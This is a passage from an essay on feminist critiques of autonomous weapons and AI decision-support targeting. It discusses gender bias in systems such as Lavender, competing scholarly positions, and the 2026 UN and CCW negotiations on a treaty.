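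Dropping "male" from the rule would spread the error evenly between the sexes by putting 200 civilian women back on the list. No feminist critic wants that, so equal treatment is not obviously the right goal either. A sign that fewer civilians show would help more. If only 0.4 per cent of civilians showed it, the software would flag about 40 civilians, men and women alike, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would be fighters, without using gender. So the engineers are partly right, but the improvement would come from better intelligence about what people do, not a better balance of men and women in the data. To find such a sign, they would need reliable records of who had been a fighter, and the American counting rule makes those records unreliable.

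Some critics reject accuracy as the standard for judging these systems. According to INCLO's *Policing FRT* (2026), facial recognition that never erred would increase the risks to human rights in policing, because it would strip people of anonymity. This argument applies only partly to war, where the law requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and a system that did so better could save lives. For Chandler, the difficulty is that the people a targeting system most needs to represent well are also the people it helps to kill.

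### The word "bias" in Geneva

States at the CCW talks have argued for years over whether to mention gender bias. Mohan and Cho date the discussion of gender and racial bias in data sets and algorithms to 2019. From 2021, delegates treated gender bias as one of the risks for states to reduce. It was still on the agenda in 2022 and 2023, but the final documents of both years left it out. Mohan and Cho do not say which states objected. In 2024 a group of states tried again with a working paper on how to address bias in autonomous weapons.

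The GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should take measures to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", as much as possible. A separate point covers automation bias. Neither gender nor race appears. The references to bias were still in the draft on 1 September 2026, when Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep them. States may yet change the wording, since the talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

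A general reference to bias can cover gender and race, so leaving them out may matter less than it seems. The word "unintended" is a more serious limit. It covers a data set with too few women, but arguably not deliberate choices such as a commander's instruction that the software flag only men, the American counting rule, or the male check in Gaza.

The December draft also says states should take the measures against bias "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete those words because it wants the text to become a binding treaty. Even a binding version would not cover Lavender, because the draft applies only to autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems.

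## What feminist critics propose: a ban, stronger human control or a new account of humans and machines

Most feminist critics of autonomous weapons want a treaty that bans them. Others would rather change who controls military AI, or use gender analysis to help armies obey existing law. The legal scholar Emily Jones doubts an assumption behind much of this debate, that a rule can separate human decisions from machine decisions. The disagreement matters most for decision-support systems such as Lavender, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover.

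### Why campaigners want a ban even without bias

On its website, Stop Killer Robots calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force" and asks visitors to sign a petition for a treaty banning killer robots. WILPF, a member of the campaign, has written a guide to the weapons that explains the gender argument to its own members. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada, another member organisation, argues in *Killer robots, feminism… and a feminist foreign policy?* that autonomous weapons would magnify the inequalities feminists are trying to dismantle, and that this alone makes a ban a feminist issue.

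Hunt also thinks the weapons are incompatible with feminist foreign policy, which measures security by the lives of marginalised people rather than by military strength. In early 2020, soon after Canada's government had instructed its foreign minister to advance efforts towards a ban, Hunt thought governments with feminist foreign policies could help achieve one within two or three years.

Conway (2020) makes the argument at greater length in *Smashing the Patriarchy*, a report for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy. Its chapters cover masculinity, gender-based violence and racism, and each ends with recommendations that include "Ban killer robots." Conway also recommends that governments move money from defence to housing, food, education and health care, and bring more girls and people of colour into science and engineering.

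Much of the report's evidence concerns bias. In a US government study, for example, facial recognition falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. This could be a reason to improve the software, but Conway also raises objections that better software would not remove. A court cannot try a machine for a war crime, and it is unclear who should answer for it instead. A weapon that finds a match will fire, even if a person at the scene might have noticed a reason not to. Conway also expects a few rich, mostly Western states to use the weapons against poorer countries and their own people. The report quotes the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who says that building fair systems sometimes means "you don't create the tool".

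The argument about power is the best reason to think that removing bias is not enough. If better training data let a weapon recognise every face equally well, a government that wanted to kill the leaders of a women's movement could find and kill them more efficiently. Campaigners also have a tactical reason not to rely on the argument about bias alone, because The Global Observatory reports that some states at the UN talks have called for more research into whether AI systems are biased at all.

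The main problem with this case is that much of it applies to weapons in general. Rich states also have the best fighter aircraft, and the money spent on tanks could pay for housing too. Conway might well accept that, but it isn't a reason for a treaty to single out autonomy. The argument about power doesn't fit every war either, since a small country resisting invasion by a stronger neighbour may also want these weapons, and its people are vulnerable too.

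The accountability argument is more specific to autonomous weapons, but it may not require a ban. States could make commanders answerable for launching a weapon whose targets they cannot predict. Conway herself recommends new legal mechanisms to bring to justice those who distinguish civilians from combatants. A campaigner could reply that such a rule would punish commanders only after people had died, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove what the commanders should have foreseen.

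### Whose control counts as human control?

The Campaign's demand for human control leaves open which humans should have it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Kanetake, 2025), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Women and International Law*, takes up this question. The corresponding author is Machiko Kanetake of Utrecht University, who probably had a co-author at the University of Amsterdam, since that university also lists the chapter among its publications.

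The chapter examines meaningful human control through three kinds of feminist thought. Liberal feminism broadly seeks equal access to rights and positions, so it draws attention to how many women design, command and negotiate over the weapons. Critical race feminism considers race and gender together, and would also draw attention to which women hold these roles. Post-modern feminism questions the categories themselves, including sharp oppositions such as man and woman. The chapter concludes that diplomats rely on the concept of human control without thinking about the humans involved, which indicates that feminist criticism of international law has not yet spread through weapons negotiations.

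The concept usually requires understanding, time and authority. The chapter adds the question of who has control and who is absent, and applies it to a weapon's development as well as its use. Control would then begin with the people who choose the data and label the examples.

The male check in Gaza shows why this could matter, although applying the point to that case is an inference. An officer who believes that men of a certain age are probably fighters may approve the same targets after 20 minutes as after 20 seconds. More time would help only if the officer, or someone else involved in the decision, used it to question that belief.

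This insight is harder to turn into a rule. A treaty can require a minimum level of training or a right to refuse, but it cannot easily specify whose outlook should be represented. Appointing more women may change little if they have to adopt the habits of the profession, as the women among Cohn's nuclear strategists did. Representation is also limited in war in a way it is not in most workplaces, because the people most affected by a targeting system live on the other side of the front and no army will invite them to help run it.

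A more modest proposal is to use gender analysis to help armies follow existing law. DCAF (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, discussed this in March 2026 with 36 experts, including military lawyers, technologists and humanitarian workers. Canada's UN mission and the Canadian Red Cross were partners in the meeting. The experts considered how to address gender bias in military AI and how to apply humanitarian law to operations that use AI. An army could, for instance, check whether its estimate of civilian harm counts the women who are indoors during a strike.

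Armies could begin this work without a treaty and apply it to decision-support systems as well. Campaigners for a ban could also see this as a danger, because a gender review could become another form that officers complete before using a weapon the campaigners think no one should have.

### Jones and the line between human and machine

In *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Emily Jones objects to treating autonomous weapons as exceptional. People already delegate parts of killing to many technologies, some more automated than others, and Jones thinks the law should address all of them. She also argues that lawyers can no longer separate military from civilian technology, because the same AI can have both uses.

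Jones's approach is posthuman feminism, which questions the idea of a self-contained human being who stands above machines and the rest of nature. Feminists have a particular reason to distrust this idea, because the supposedly universal human has often been modelled on a man. Jones also draws on xenofeminism, a movement that hopes to use technology for liberation, but she warns its supporters not to forget technology's "dark sides".

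Jones develops the argument in a later book, which the legal scholar Fleur Johns discusses for Völkerrechtsblog. In Jones's account, humans and machines "are already working together to make life/death decisions". A soldier may take drugs to stay alert or wear a device that locates gunfire. The operators of a Patriot air-defence system are formally in charge, but the automation leaves them little practical control. Debating when machines will take over from humans overlooks these arrangements. It also allows a government such as Britain's to promise that machines will not take over, while it continues to develop systems that combine them with people.

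Jones's account fits Lavender better than the Campaign's distinction does. An officer formally approved each target, but the ratings, the check that the target was male and the pressure to work quickly had already largely determined the decision. A rule that only required a human to be present would leave most of these influences unaddressed.

But a law needs a line somewhere, and a line can be useful even if it doesn't follow a natural boundary. No biological event happens to everyone at 18, yet states use that age to decide who can vote. They could likewise agree that a person must approve each attack on human beings, while admitting that software will influence the approval. Jones's argument shows that such a rule would be incomplete, but not that states would be better off without it.

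Johns finds the argument persuasive but raises two concerns. The first, mainly theoretical, is that Jones uses posthuman feminism as a tool for making regulation more effective, which puts the scholar back in the position of a human mastering her instruments. The second, more practical concern is that looking for new regulation can suggest that the law has so far been absent, when contracts, company law and military alliances already support firms such as Raytheon. Changing those laws might do more to slow the spread of these systems. Johns thinks scholars can pursue both routes.

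### Heller's case against "the human"

Heller defends autonomous weapons by attacking the standard against which critics judge them. Schwarz and Renic (2025) set out his case and then answer it in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, published in the Harvard National Security Journal. He rejects the claims that only humans have moral judgment, suffer, take risks and can kill with dignity. He argues that the machine makes no moral decision, because people determine what kinds of targets it will attack. He compares it with older weapons such as CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine.

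Heller also argues that soldiers are overconfident, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and rely on stereotypes, and that training has had only limited success in correcting these errors. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution". His sharpest objection is that a ban based on principle would apply even if the weapons reduced civilian casualties.

This is a problem for the Campaign, which relies on human judgment as a safeguard but blames human prejudice for the bias in the machines. If people put the bias there, returning the decision to people may bring it back. The Campaign's best answer is probably to emphasise responsibility instead of comparing the virtues of humans and machines, since a court can try a prejudiced officer. Heller can reply that a court can also try the people who programmed and launched the weapon. The dispute then depends on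 whether those people could foresee what the weapon would do.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, deny that critics need to idealise human beings. They argue that the laws of war were written for fallible humans who nevertheless understand what it means to kill someone, and that a machine lacks this understanding however well it performs. They also think Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. As evidence that software can recognise objects, he cites a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy and a figure of nearly 95 per cent from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

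These figures are poor evidence about a battlefield, but an argument from error rates gets weaker as the technology improves. Schwarz and Renic accept that some of the problems will probably diminish. In their example from Project Maven, operators could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, in what the journalist Katrina Manson called a "rapid staccato" of acceptance. This is far from Heller's rational machine, but it also supports his view that a human supervisor guarantees little. The argument from understanding would hold however accurate the weapons became, but its supporters would have to accept more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons proved safer.

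Heller (2025) answered his critics in the same symposium with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The title shows that he still maintained that the critique of these weapons fetishizes “the human.”

That charge is much harder to bring against Jones. She doesn't claim that unaided humans make better decisions, because she doubts that unaided humans are making these decisions at all. Her argument also creates a problem for Heller, who writes of warfare that "eliminates human control" while insisting that people choose what the machine will attack. If they do, their stereotypes can influence that choice, and the weapon may repeat them in every attack. This reply to Heller is an inference from Jones's position.

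Heller and Jones both stress how much autonomous weapons have in common with existing practice, but Heller uses that continuity to make the new weapons seem acceptable. Jones can resist his conclusion only by showing that some existing practices are already wrong. The evidence from Gaza would help her show this more than any theory of what a human is.

### Where Schippers stands

Schippers's clearest proposals concern the regulation of civilian technology. *Coronavirus* (Schippers, 2020) discusses police drones that monitored people during pandemic lockdowns. She worries that police could link the footage to facial recognition and that surveillance would continue after the emergency. She also says that using drones with loudspeakers to shame people in public "violates people's dignity". She argues that pandemic measures and the technologies behind them must be "lawful, necessary, proportionate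 and time-limited", and asks for independent ethics reviews and human rights impact assessments.

These conditions imply that police may use a drone if its use meets them, whereas the Campaign thinks no conditions could justify an autonomous weapon that targets people. The article shouldn't be read as Schippers's policy on weapons, partly because terms such as "proportionate" have a different meaning in war. In human rights law, a proportionate measure restricts people's rights no more than its purpose justifies. In the law of war, an attack can be proportionate even if it kills bystanders, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

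Impact assessments would be easier to adapt. Many states already have a treaty duty to review whether new weapons are legal, under the provision that the group Article 36 is named after. Reviewers could add questions about gender and race, much as DCAF's experts discussed for military AI generally. Schippers has not proposed this herself.

In her University of Strathclyde profile, Schippers says she wants regulation to be "anchored in best practice in international human rights law". She has co-written a study of the European Union's AI Act and advises a project on principles for governing biometrics. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the weapons she once wrote about. Another of her projects develops standards for using satellite images and other public data as evidence of human rights abuses and violations of humanitarian law. Such evidence could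 help courts hold people responsible after an attack, whether or not software chose the target.

On 19 October 2026 she gave a talk called "The (f)utility of a human rights-based approach to AI regulation". The pun suggests that she was weighing whether the approach is useful or futile. She does not appear to have published the talk, and the title alone does not show which side she took.

There is no public sign that Schippers has endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons or worked with the Campaign. Her profile mentions neither, and her attendance at the UN meeting in Geneva in 2019 is not evidence of campaigning. Her published proposals are closest to regulation with human oversight. She also partly agrees with Jones, since she warned in her 2018 article that a fixation on rogue robots distracts from what people do with AI.

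### What states had agreed by late 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to begin negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a first step towards treaty talks. In October, 163 states supported a resolution on the weapons at the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority vote but cannot impose a treaty on its members.

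The CCW's Review Conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can veto a proposal. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Stanciuc reports that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

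In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates such a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

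The final decision gives government experts until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, but doesn't say whether it will be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The campaign's description is more accurate if the decision is judged against the ban the campaign wanted, because it doesn't commit any state to prohibit anything.

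Hunt hoped that feminist foreign policy would unite governments behind a ban, but the results have been mixed. Hunt counted both Mexico and France among the governments with such a policy. Mexico and six other countries proposed starting negotiations, but France preferred a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Løvold now expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this with landmines in 1997, after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could set stricter rules and perhaps even cover decision-support systems, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.
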